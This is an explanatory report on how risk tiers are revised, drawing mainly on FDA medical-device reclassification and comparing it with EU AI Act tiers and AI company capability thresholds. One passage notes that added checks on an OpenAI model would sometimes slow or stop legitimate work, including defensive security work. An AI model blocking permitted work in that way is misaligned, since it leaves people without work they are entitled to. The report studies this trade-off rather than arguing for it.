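# How risk tiers for AI systems could be revised as evidence accumulates

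## Risk tiers and the ways they can be revised

A risk tier is a category in a law or policy that sets the duties for everything in it. Lawmakers use tiers when products of the same general type differ widely in danger. For example, American law classifies both toothbrushes and pacemakers as medical devices, but hardly anyone would require clinical trials for a toothbrush or sell a pacemaker without them. The European Union's AI Act and the safety policies of several AI companies similarly attach heavier duties to the AI uses or models that seem most dangerous.

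Every tier has a test for what belongs in it and a set of duties that follow. Some tests are lists of named products or uses, and anything unnamed stays out. Others are thresholds, such as a level of some measurable quantity or testable ability. Anything that passes the threshold belongs in the tier, even a product that didn't exist when the rule took effect. When revising a tier, an official can remove one entry from a list without affecting the rest, whereas moving a threshold can change the tier of everything near it.

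The people who write these rules usually work from early evidence, and some of their assumptions turn out wrong. Moving a product up means placing it in a stricter tier, and moving it down means placing it in a lighter one. For medical devices, the official term for either move is reclassification.

### The three US device classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into Classes I, II and III under a 1976 law. It classifies generic types of device, such as "clinical mercury thermometer", and every maker's version of a type falls in the same class. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives a count of about 1,700 types. The class depends on the device's risk and its intended use, so a scalpel labeled for cutting tissue in general may fall in a different class from one labeled for making incisions in the cornea.

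Class I is the lowest tier and typically includes devices such as manual toothbrushes. Their makers must meet only general controls, the basic duties that apply to devices of every class unless a regulation exempts the type. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists these duties, which include registering factories, following good manufacturing practice, labeling products honestly and filing adverse event reports when a device may have caused or contributed to harm.

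The mercury thermometer is a Class II device. For this class, the FDA adds special controls, such as performance standards, patient registries or required warnings, which it writes separately for each device type. Most Class II devices also need 510(k) clearance before they can be sold, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class I devices need the same clearance in principle, but the FDA exempts about 74% of them.

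Class III covers devices that support life or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury, such as implanted pacemakers. These devices need premarket approval (PMA), which FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes as the most stringent type of premarket submission. Each maker must show that its own device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data.

The FDA also puts a device in Class III when it has too little information to say whether lighter controls would be enough. A novel device with no equivalent on the market goes there by default, whatever its actual risk, but its maker can use De novo classification to have it placed directly in Class I or II. Class III therefore contains both devices known to be dangerous and devices whose risk is poorly understood, and new evidence can show how risky the latter are.

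### Tiers for AI uses and AI models

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, has one set of tiers for uses of AI and another for the underlying models. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, describes four levels for uses. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and these systems must meet the Act's main safety requirements. The third covers systems such as chatbots, which must meet disclosure requirements. The Act sets no further requirements for the many systems at the bottom level.

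The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. Either it is part of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. A listed system can stay out of the tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An unlisted use starts with none of the high-risk duties, which is the reverse of how American law treats a novel device.

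General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have no single intended use to classify, so the Act sorts them by capability into two tiers. The stricter tier is for models with systemic risk, whose developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion. Compute is a useful proxy for capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested what the model can do.

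AI companies have set their own thresholds, which describe a model's abilities directly. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers stricter safeguards once a model has it or may have it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

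Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs thresholds with safeguards in a table. One row covers models that could significantly help a person with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do itself, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not bind itself to the industry column unless competitors act likewise, so those measures are recommendations, though they look like duties. No regulator enforces the other column either, because the policy is voluntary.

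### Four kinds of revision

A risk tier pairs a test with a set of duties, so "revising a tier" can mean several kinds of change, each needing different evidence.

A regulator can move a whole product type to a different risk class. In 2016 the FDA moved surgical mesh for the vaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse up into Class III, which affected every maker of such mesh at once. Moves down are more common. FDA's *Reclassification* lists all moves from 2013 to 2025, 33 down and 10 up. There were fewer separate decisions than those totals suggest, because the FDA counts variants individually. Four of the ten upward moves, for example, were kinds of blood lancet that it reclassified together in 2021. The evidence for a move has to hold for the type in general, so one badly made product doesn't show that the type is in the wrong class.

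Regulators and developers can also move the boundary between tiers without learning anything new about a particular product. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. A model now meets the threshold if it could stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Such a rewrite can change a model's tier even though the model itself has not changed. Similarly, the AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

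A company or regulator can also move a single product or model to a different tier without changing the threshold. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it first thought might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. In further tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. These tests concern one model and provide little evidence about the next. Similarly, EU law lets the European Commission designate a named model as one with systemic risk and later reassess it at the developer's request (European Commission, *Article 52*).

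The least conspicuous kind of revision changes the duties while the tier stays the same. Software that sorts job applications was a high-risk AI system under the AI Act of 2024 and still is. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, they now start in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products; the Act's general starting date was August 2026. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards developers were meant to follow. Until the duties begin, the "high-risk" label has little of its intended effect, though a reader who checked only the list of high-risk uses would notice no change.

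Companies can do the same through a less formal process. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard for more dangerous models no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It did not change the capability thresholds that trigger the standard.

These categories don't cover every case cleanly. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, whether the company observes the doubling or expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 2026 in which Anthropic said that it had met this threshold because of the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet it. The company's research programme as a whole crossed the threshold, rather than any single model.

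### Two errors

A tier can be too strict or too lenient. If it is too strict, makers pay for tests that the risk doesn't warrant, useful products arrive late or never, and firms that cannot afford the review leave the market. If it is too lenient, products that stricter requirements would have fixed or stopped go on to injure people.

Regulators learn of these errors in very different ways. Adverse event reporting is among the general controls, so injuries can be recorded even for devices in the lightest class. These records are rough, since a report states only that the device *may* have contributed to the harm, and the number of reports means little unless someone knows how many devices are in use. Still, regulators can count the reports, and injured people can speak for themselves.

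When strict rules lead a small company not to develop a device, nobody reports the loss, and the patients who would have used the device don't know they missed anything. An economist can try to estimate the loss from prices, delays or the number of applications, but any estimate depends on a guess about what makers would have done under lighter rules. Some losses from strict rules are visible, mostly where the product already exists and users can complain when a task stops halfway. For example, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, and it warned users that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

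Harm that a strict tier prevents is just as hard to see. Suppose that a Class III device injures very few patients. The device may be safe and the class too strict, or premarket approval may have kept dangerous versions off the market. The regulator cannot tell which from injury counts within Class III. Moving that type of device to a lower class and tracking injuries would help to answer the question, but more patients could be injured if the regulator has guessed wrong.

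The tier in which a product starts also affects which early mistakes are more likely. American device law puts novel devices in the highest class, so early mistakes should tend to be too strict, and makers who want a lower class have a reason to bring evidence. The AI Act leaves unlisted uses outside the high-risk tier, so early mistakes should tend to be too lenient, and developers, who are best placed to know about a problem, have little reason to report it.

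Counting injuries hardly works for the gravest AI risks. OpenAI's framework counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands or does economic damage of at least several hundred billion dollars, and OpenAI accepts there that safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened. Waiting for injuries on that scale would mean acting too late, so a company has to rely on tests of what a model can do. These tests are only indirect evidence of harm, because an attack also needs someone willing to carry it out and a target that fails to stop it. Years without a disaster wouldn't prove that a capability threshold is too low, since the safeguards might have prevented one.

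Medical devices are the main case for studying how risk tiers are revised, because the United States has about fifty years of records of devices moving to higher and lower risk classes. AI law has no comparable record yet, because the AI Act dates from 2024 and most of its high-risk duties have not taken effect.

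## How the US regulator moves a medical device between classes

The class in which a medical device starts in the United States depends partly on whether its type was already on sale on May 28, 1976, when Congress created the three classes in the Medical Device Amendments. This distinction still affects who can ask the FDA to move a type of device to another class, which procedure applies, and which duties its makers have while they wait for a decision.

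### Where a device starts

The FDA had to classify the older device types case by case. A panel of outside experts recommended a class, the FDA published the recommendation with a proposed regulation, the public commented, and the FDA issued a final regulation. It has classified most of the older types this way, according to its 2016 order *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ*. Makers of an older type placed in Class III didn't need premarket approval (PMA) immediately. They could keep introducing new versions with 510(k) clearance until the FDA formally called for PMA applications under section 515 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

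Devices newer than the 1976 law start in Class III automatically, under section 513(f)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but in practice few stay there. For *Medical Devices* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined about 50,000 devices that makers had listed with the FDA between 2003 and 2007. It found that only about 1% had come through premarket approval, while 31% had 510(k) clearance and 67% were exempt from review.

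Most new products leave Class III through the 510(k) route. The maker compares its device with a "predicate", an existing device that does not need premarket approval. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the new technology is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. A predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an earlier one. GAO noted that a device submitted in 2008 could be compared with the twentieth version of a device sold before 1976.

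In 2005 the FDA spent about $18,200 reviewing an average 510(k) submission and about $870,000 reviewing an application for premarket approval (PMA). The standard fees in 2009 were $3,693 for a 510(k) and $200,725 for a PMA. The agency also inspects the factory before granting a PMA, which it generally doesn't do for a 510(k). Moving a type of device from Class III to Class II therefore makes reviewing each new product roughly fifty times cheaper, before counting any savings on clinical trials.

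### De novo classification

Congress added de novo classification in 1997 for devices that have no predicate. At first, a maker had to submit a 510(k) application, have the FDA reject it, and then ask for a lower class. Since 2012, a maker that finds no suitable predicate has been able to apply directly. The FDA must answer with a written order within 120 days.

On November 30, 2026, the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices, published FDA orders placing two kinds of AI software in Class II (The Priority Review, *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026*, 2026). One kind predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a procedure that destroys diseased tissue. The other searches video from a swallowed camera capsule for possible lesions in the gut. The FDA had made both decisions almost three years earlier, in December 2023, and the 2026 orders only wrote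 them into the Code of Federal Regulations.

The delay did not keep competitors out. According to RegDataLab's *QZF*, a page on this device type, the first capsule product was Ankon Technologies' NaviCam ProScan, which the FDA classified on December 12, 2023. A second company, Digestaid, applied for 510(k) clearance of its capsule software in March 2025. The FDA found the software substantially equivalent in March 2026, eight months before the type appeared in the regulations. One maker's successful De novo request thus opens the cheaper 510(k) route to later makers.

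However, anyone relying on the published regulations would have missed the new type for all that time, and some delays are longer. In April 2026, the FDA (2026) codified a classification it had made in May 2019 for a surgical instrument that helps select patients for an orthopedic implant.

The special controls in a De novo order provide much of the assurance that premarket approval would otherwise provide. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) lists them in full for software that takes measurements from medical images. Caption Health asked the FDA in September 2022 to classify its program for measuring how well the heart pumps, and 149 days later the FDA placed it in Class II. Makers of such software must describe their training data and test the program on separate data, with enough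 cases from important groups of patients to measure its performance in each. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail. If a maker plans to modify the algorithm after clearance, it must document the planned changes and assess their risks in advance. A product that does not meet these controls falls outside this device type and therefore returns to Class III.

The law treats a De novo decision as the device's first classification, even though the device was automatically in Class III before it. The FDA therefore leaves these decisions out of its reclassification statistics.

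### Moving a type that already has a class

Under Section 513(e), the FDA can move a type of device that it has already classified to a higher or lower class. It can begin on its own initiative or in response to a petition from any "interested person". Before it can issue a final order, it must publish a proposed order with a summary of the evidence, hold a meeting of an expert panel and consider public comments. The panel can meet before the FDA publishes the proposed order. For vaginal mesh, the panel met in 2011 and the proposed order followed in 2014.

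The legal test for each move is whether a given set of controls can provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Moving a device type from Class II up to Class III requires evidence that general and special controls together cannot provide it. Moving a type from Class III down to Class II requires evidence that they can, and moving it down to Class I requires evidence that general controls are enough by themselves. A device can therefore carry a serious risk and still belong in Class II if someone can write special controls that deal with the risk. Because the test covers effectiveness as well as safety, a harmless device that may not work can fail it.

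A device type belongs in Class III if the lighter controls are inadequate and it either supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. When an expert panel considers a move, it works through these criteria one at a time. In September 2020, for example, a panel discussed non-invasive bone growth stimulators, which use electromagnetic fields or ultrasound to help fractures and spinal fusions heal. FDA's *Physical Medicine Devices; Reclassification of Non-Invasive Bone Growth Stimulators* (2026) reports that the members agreed unanimously that general controls alone were too weak, that there was enough information to write special controls, and that the devices posed no unreasonable risk. One member thought the devices were important enough to health to stay in Class III, because a fracture that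 fails to heal can do lasting damage. The others replied that the unhealed fracture was the original problem, not something the device had caused.

#### What counts as new information

Reclassification under section 513(e) must be based on "new information". This includes studies that did not exist when the FDA first classified the device, and older studies that nobody had shown to the agency. It also includes data that the FDA considered the first time, if the agency has reason to interpret them differently. The FDA cites court decisions that allow it to reevaluate such data when medical science has changed or when Congress has given the agency new powers.

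In 1990 Congress changed the definition of Class II. The FDA thought that the new definition, together with longer experience of the devices, might justify moving many types of device to a lower class. A type could thus become eligible for a lower class without any new trial, because the regulator had better tools for managing the risk.

The information must also be "valid scientific evidence", a requirement that courts applied in the 1980s in cases including one on contact lenses. FDA regulations define the term fairly broadly. It includes controlled trials, partly controlled studies, well-documented case histories by qualified experts and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device, but not isolated case reports, random experience or unsupported opinions. Experts must be able to conclude fairly and responsibly from the evidence that there is reasonable assurance the device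 is safe and effective for its stated use.

#### Why the evidence must be public

In general, the FDA can rely only on publicly available evidence. This rule excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as the contents of a pending PMA application. It lets outsiders check the case for a move, but it also means that the FDA may hold good data it cannot use.

That restriction would be especially awkward for Class III devices, since much of the evidence about them is in makers' PMA applications. Congress therefore made an exception, known as the six-year rule. Six years after approving a PMA application, the FDA may use the clinical and preclinical test results in it to reclassify the device. The FDA still may not use manufacturing methods, product composition or other trade secrets. It relied on this rule for the bone growth stimulators, using trials that earlier makers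 had run to win their own approvals. Later competitors will benefit from that evidence when they use the cheaper route.

#### The route for newer types

The bone growth stimulators reached the market after 1976, and the FDA moved them under section 513(f)(3), which applies to device types that were put in Class III automatically. This procedure can only move a device type down, to Class I or II. The FDA, a manufacturer or an importer can start it, but the wider public can't. The agency can choose whether to consult a panel about a petition.

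The case also shows how long a move can take. A petitioner asked for a lower class in 2005, and a panel considered the request in 2006, but the petitioner then withdrew it. In 2015 the FDA named the devices as candidates for a lower class, and in August 2020 it proposed the move. The final order came in April 2026, five years and eight months after the proposal and about 21 years after the petition.

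Panels only advise the FDA, which accepted some of this panel's recommendations and rejected others. It added tests for overheating, because the devices can heat metal implants and damage the tissue around them. It rejected the panel's proposal that manufacturers monitor how well the devices work after they go on sale, citing the devices' long record of safe use and the ordinary duty to report adverse events. None of the approved devices had needed a study after approval, so the proposal would have given manufacturers a duty in the lower class that they had not had in the higher one.

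### The backlog of older types

The device revisions that took the FDA longest were ones Congress had planned from the start. When the agency began regulating devices in the late 1970s, it let makers of more than 170 older Class III types use 510(k) clearance. The FDA's *515 Program Initiative* explains that this was meant to be temporary, until the agency either moved each type to a lower class or kept it in Class III and required premarket approval (PMA) applications.

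By the late 1980s, the FDA had still not called for applications for many of these types. In 1990 Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act, which gave the agency until December 1, 1995 to collect makers' safety data and decide the class of each remaining type. In 1994 the FDA responded with a plan for 117 types, sorted by how risky they seemed and how likely they were to move to a lower class. It set dates for starting the work but not for finishing it. The table shows what GAO found when it checked in October 2008, almost 13 years after the deadline.

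| The FDA's view in 1994 | Types | Moved down | PMA now required | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority, with an unreasonably high risk | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Less urgent, but not considered a candidate to move down | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Strong candidate to move down | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Rarely used any more | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| All types in the plan | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The FDA's early judgments only moderately predicted the results. It did not expect the 42 device types in the top two rows to move down, but 18 had done so, including a third of those it had thought most dangerous. The counts can't show whether the FDA was too severe at first or makers had since learned to control the risks.

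The agency also made more progress where less was at stake. Of the 53 types that now needed premarket approval, hardly anyone still used 39, and only 14 were in wider use. The FDA may have moved devices to a lower class quickly when it handled them in bulk. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Issues First Mass Downclassification Of Preamendments Class III Devices* reports that the agency moved 38 older types to Class II in one action.

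Meanwhile, makers kept using the lighter 510(k) route. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 228 submissions for Class III devices this way and approved 170 original PMA applications. Two-thirds of the 228 were for device types that the FDA's database flagged as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk, compared with a quarter of Class II clearances. Twenty of the 228 were for metal-on-metal hip joints, which the FDA had marked as high priority in 1994.

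GAO recommended that the agency deal quickly with every remaining type. The health department agreed but gave no date. Makers had little reason to press for one, since delay let them keep using the cheaper review. Makers of a newer type stuck in Class III, by contrast, have a reason to petition for reclassification, because delay leaves the strict duties in place.

#### The 2012 reform

In 2009 the FDA began a program to decide the class of the 26 remaining device types, including some that were not in the 1994 plan, such as automated external defibrillators. For each type, it would collect the existing evidence, consult a panel, propose a class, review the comments and publish a final decision.

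Until July 2012, the FDA had to issue a regulation to move a device type under section 513(e) or call for PMA applications under section 515. Congress then replaced the regulation with an administrative order through the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act. The change was meant to spare the FDA the economic analysis and White House budget office clearance that a federal regulation often needs before publication. The FDA still had to do the scientific work and take public comments, and the new procedure required a panel meeting for every device type.

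The dates in FDA's *515 Project Status* show no obvious increase in speed after the agency switched from regulations to orders. It settled seven of the 26 types by regulation in 2011 and the first half of 2012, then 17 by order from 2013 to 2016, about four a year. The comparison is rough because the early cases may have been easier. In six of the first seven, the FDA kept the type in Class III and so had no special controls to write. Still, paperwork was evidently not the only cause of the delay.

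In 2014 the FDA set a goal of finishing the work by the second quarter of 2015. At the end of that year, nine device types were still unfinished. GAO recorded the work as complete in December 2019, 24 years after the deadline in the 1990 law and 43 years after Congress created the classes.

Ten device types stayed in Class III and now need premarket approval, including defibrillators, implantable pacemakers and the metal-on-metal hips. Another ten moved to a lower class, including external pacemakers and a type of dental implant. The FDA split the other six, including electroconvulsive therapy devices, by use or technology, keeping part of each in Class III and moving the rest down. Each of these six types had been too broad for a single class to be correct.

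The FDA has already changed some of these decisions. In 2011 it kept the female condom in Class III. In 2018 it moved the single-use version to Class II, renamed it the "single-use internal condom", and left only the multiple-use version in Class III.

### Counting the moves

The FDA lists 33 moves down and 10 moves up for 2013 to 2025, all of them after the reform. The busiest year was 2016, with 12 entries, and there were none in 2022 or 2023.

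Each entry is a product code, a three-character label for a kind of product, and the ten moves up came from just six decisions:

- sunlamps for tanning, in 2014
- vaginal mesh (two codes), in 2016
- surgical instruments for use with such mesh, in 2017
- influenza antigen tests, in 2017
- surgical staplers for internal use, in 2021
- blood lancets (four codes), in 2021

When the moves down are also grouped by the regulation each one changed, the 33 entries become 29. Moves down then outnumber moves up by almost five to one, compared with about three to one in the raw count.

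Much of the downward movement also came from the backlog. Nineteen of the 33 entries belong to the 26 leftover types or to products that the FDA split off from them. In those cases the agency was making a decision that had been overdue since the 1970s, and new findings about the devices did not necessarily prompt it. The other 14 downward entries came over 13 years, or about one a year among roughly 1,700 device types. The low number doesn't mean that all the other types are in the right class, because the FDA may never have looked at many of them again.

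The count also covers only one of the FDA's centers, the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, and leaves out petitions that failed and proposals that the agency dropped. It omits cases in which makers' duties changed but the device's class did not. When the FDA called for PMA applications for defibrillators in 2015, their makers faced a much stricter review, but the devices had been in Class III all along. Similarly, the FDA can exempt a Class II device type from 510(k) clearance without moving it to Class I.

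The largest omission is De novo classification. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of the device center's announcements, includes 25 notices from August to early November 2026 that classified a new type of device, and only four about reclassification. The classification notices lag behind the decisions, as the capsule software shows, so they don't measure how many requests the FDA granted that autumn. But they suggest that far more kinds of device leave Class III when they first reach the market than through a later review of the whole type.

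In 2026 the FDA issued at least three final orders moving device types to a lower class. In March it moved two types of device that help doctors assess possible skin cancers, under a docket opened in 2022 (FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices for Melanoma* (2026)). It issued the order on bone growth stimulators in April.

In August the FDA moved a group of laboratory tests into class II. The tests look for genetic changes in tumor tissue and help match patients with cancer drugs. PolicyRisk's *Cancer Tests Downgraded to Class II* (2026) describes how the special controls changed between the proposal and the final order. The FDA dropped a requirement for data on how long the test chemicals stay stable, and it agreed to consider substitute samples alongside real patient specimens in some studies. Tests that already had premarket approval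 can stay on sale under that approval.

These three orders cover eight product codes, so they would add eight entries to the FDA's count. All three concern device types that came after 1976 and started in Class III, the highest class, automatically rather than by anyone's choice. The FDA has turned to these types now that it has finished the older backlog.

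## Moving devices down: the evidence accepted and refused

Between 1982 and 1994 the FDA proposed moving rigid gas permeable contact lenses from Class III to Class I, then decided to leave them in Class III, and finally put those for daily wear in Class II. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence of safety, and the same disagreement came up again in later moves.

### Contact lenses, 1981 to 1994

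Rigid gas permeable lenses are firm, like the original hard lenses, but let oxygen reach the cornea. They and soft lenses were fairly new in the 1970s, and the FDA regulated both as drugs. In 1976 Congress created the device classes and put devices that the FDA had been treating as new drugs in Class III. In early 1981 a manufacturers' association petitioned the agency to move both kinds of lens to a lower class.

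*Contact Lens Manufacturers Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (Ginsburg, 1985), the court opinion that upheld the FDA's eventual refusal, gives the fullest account of what followed. In November 1982 the FDA proposed Class I for the rigid lenses. It cited clinical studies and argued that the lack of published reports of serious, irreversible harm also showed they were safe. After a public hearing and several rounds of comments, it withdrew the proposal in December 1983. It dropped a similar proposal for soft lenses four months later.

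By then the FDA had decided that the studies it had praised a year earlier were not valid scientific evidence. It also withdrew the argument it had based on the lack of harm reports. Dozens of eye-care professionals had written that none of their patients had had a serious problem with the lenses. The FDA discounted these letters because such testimony can reveal a danger but cannot establish that there is none.

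Better evidence existed, but the FDA could not use it. Every approved rigid lens had passed premarket approval (PMA), so its maker had already convinced the agency that it was safe and effective. But the law barred the FDA from citing one maker's trade secrets in a decision that would help competitors, and Congress had not yet created the six-year rule. Outsiders had little evidence to offer instead. According to *The Role of Federal Policy*, a chapter of a 1984 study for Congress, the larger manufacturers ran almost all clinical studies of contact lenses and owned the results. A clinical trial usually took six to twelve months and cost $250,000 to $350,000, which was a serious obstacle for a small firm.

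Ginsburg found another of the FDA's objections far more persuasive. Even perfect data on existing lenses would not show that a new one was safe, because a small change in the plastic or the manufacturing process could affect safety unpredictably. To compare a new lens properly with an old one, the FDA would need the same data it demanded for premarket approval. Laboratory standards could not replace those data, because nobody had shown that lenses meeting them would perform well in the eye.

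The FDA was less demanding about the older hard lenses, which had been on the market since the early 1950s. In January 1982 it had proposed Class II for them, apparently relying on its panel members' clinical experience. Ginsburg pointed out that a long safe history is no evidence about hard lenses that have not been made yet.

#### A change in the burden of proof

Until 1990, anyone who wanted to move the lenses to a lower class had to show that lighter controls would be enough. The Safe Medical Devices Act of that year reversed the burden of proof for daily-wear lenses by requiring the FDA to put them in Class II unless, by November 28, 1993, it published a finding that they met the criteria for Class III.

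FDA published no such finding, and the lenses moved to Class II on March 4, 1994, 13 years after the petitions. *Medical Devices; Reclassification of the Daily Wear Soft and Daily Wear Nonhydrophilic* (1994), the reclassification order, stated FDA's belief that special controls could ensure safety and effectiveness, but cited no clinical study. The economist Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, attributes most of the delay to the makers' confidential data. Minutes of an FDA panel meeting in October 1993 still recorded that the key data were in PMA applications and not publicly available. The lenses moved when a legal deadline passed, without anyone having to publish the evidence that had been missing in 1983.

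The FDA replaced premarket approval with guidance on the chemical, toxicological and microbiological tests that makers should run on a new lens. If those tests revealed characteristics not found in lenses already on sale, the maker might also need a clinical study. This partly addressed the agency's earlier worry about future lenses. Limiting trials to such cases was a large change from 1983, when the agency had said that "there is no substitute for clinical trials".

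The order did not cover lenses that people wear overnight. Contact lens users had been developing corneal ulcers, and in 1989 manufacturers cut the labeled limit for continuous wear from 30 days to seven, according to the trade magazine Contact Lens Spectrum. The current regulation, eCFR's *Soft (hydrophilic) contact lens*, still puts soft lenses intended only for daily wear in Class II and those intended for extended wear in Class III.

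The FDA then proposed, in 1996, moving cleaning solutions and other lens care products to a lower class, and its use of evidence again drew criticism. Charles Kyper, a former FDA official who had directed reclassification, objected that the proposal neither summarized the safety data nor listed its sources, so outsiders had nothing to support or challenge (The Gray Sheet, *Scientific basis for contact lens accessory downclassification questioned by ex-FDAer Charles Kyper*). The FDA moved the products to Class II the following year (FDA, 1997).

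### Electroconvulsive therapy

Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) uses an electric current to trigger a brief seizure in an anesthetized patient, mainly to treat severe depression. The FDA put the devices in Class III in 1979. It consulted a panel in January 2011, proposed a partial move down in December 2015 and issued the final order in December 2018, almost eight years after the panel met.

The 2015 proposal covered only adults with a severe depressive episode who had not responded to other treatment or needed a rapid response. It drew more than 3,400 comments, many of which included research, and the FDA considered over 400 articles from its ECT dockets. The order, FDA's *Neurological Devices; Reclassification of Electroconvulsive Therapy Devices* (2018), lowered the minimum age to 13 and added catatonia, a condition in which patients may stop moving and speaking.

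#### The evidence on memory and catatonia

Damage to memory was a central safety question. In a Scottish study of 126 patients, scores on a spatial memory test were lower for up to three months after treatment but had improved by six months. A study of 199 patients found that the number of earlier ECT sessions had no measurable effect on cognitive performance. In a study of 16 adolescents, attention, recall and verbal fluency were all worse a week after treatment but had recovered when researchers retested them after about eight and a half months.

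These studies are reasonable evidence that the average patient's test scores recover. They are weaker evidence about rare, lasting losses, which a study of 126 people could easily miss. They are also weaker evidence about adolescents. The FDA had 29 articles on younger patients, but the other group of children and adolescents it described in detail included only 22 people.

The evidence for catatonia was of a different kind, with no randomized trials in 2011 or in 2018. The 2011 panel had split evenly, and the FDA at first planned to require premarket approval for this use. By 2018, more case series and reviews of patient records had been published. One 2015 review combined eight studies covering 346 patients and found that between 80% and 100% responded to treatment.

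The FDA accepted this uncontrolled evidence partly because it thought a placebo effect unlikely in patients who barely speak or move. That is a good reply to the placebo objection, though it doesn't address the possibility that doctors publish their successes more often than their failures, or that some patients would have recovered on other treatment. But the condition can be fatal, and several panel members who favored Class II had stressed the need to treat it quickly.

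The order left ECT devices for schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and mania in Class III because the FDA judged the evidence insufficient. Makers that wanted to keep selling devices for those uses had 90 days to file PMA applications. The FDA had few reports on children aged 12 and under and did not reconsider that age group. Brennan (2018), in *FDA Reclassifies Some ECT Devices*, quotes the agency's explanation that ECT for the reclassified uses "has been well studied and is better understood than other uses".

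#### Testimony from doctors and patients

Many doctors described their experience with ECT in the comments, and patients and relatives wrote both for and against the move. The American Psychiatric Association had strongly advocated it, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Downgrades Risk Category for Certain Uses of ECT* (2018). The FDA did not count the individual accounts on either side as valid scientific evidence because they lacked enough detail about how doctors had used the device and what had happened to patients. The agency cited its 1983 decision on contact lenses to support its position on doctors' testimony.

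The two decisions differ on whether testimony can count against a device. In the contact lens case, the FDA said that testimony could help disprove safety but not prove it. In the ECT order, FDA officials accepted that informal reports can be an early warning of danger, but said that they don't count in deciding a device's class. A patient's letter about permanent memory loss therefore had no more formal weight than a letter of thanks. The FDA did separately review the adverse event reports in its own database, so complaints could still reach it that way.

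### Medical image analyzers

In 2020, the FDA moved medical image analyzers to a lower risk class, an early case of it doing so for AI-like software. These programs use pattern recognition to mark places on an X-ray, mammogram or ultrasound image that a clinician should look at again. The change covered programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules or tooth decay on X-rays.

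This move was also slow. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2018) lists panel meetings in March 2008 and November 2009, and an April 2015 notice that the FDA was considering Class II. The FDA formally proposed the change in June 2018 and issued the final order in January 2020, almost 12 years after the first meeting.

The FDA based its case partly on a comparison with other detection software that it already regulated in Class II, including programs that look for lung nodules and colon polyps on CT scans. When it proposed the move, it said the Class III programs appeared to have a similar safety profile, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency also had almost 20 years of experience reviewing the Class III programs.

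Only two parties commented on the proposal. One supported the move but wanted makers to collect data after sale, when necessary, to check that the software performed as well in clinics as it had in tests. It also asked for periodic retraining of clinicians and a quality assurance process. FDA rejected all three requests in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). The agency had never required studies after approval for these programs, it had received no adverse event reports about them in ten years, and the only recall was of a product distributed without approval.

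The FDA was again treating a lack of harm reports as evidence, 36 years after it had withdrawn that argument for contact lenses. This time it used the argument more cautiously, to reject an extra requirement, and it kept its general power to order surveillance after sale. But a lack of reports is weak evidence for this kind of product. If the software fails to mark a tumor and the radiologist also misses it, the error looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. The patient may not learn of it for years, and nobody may think to report the software.

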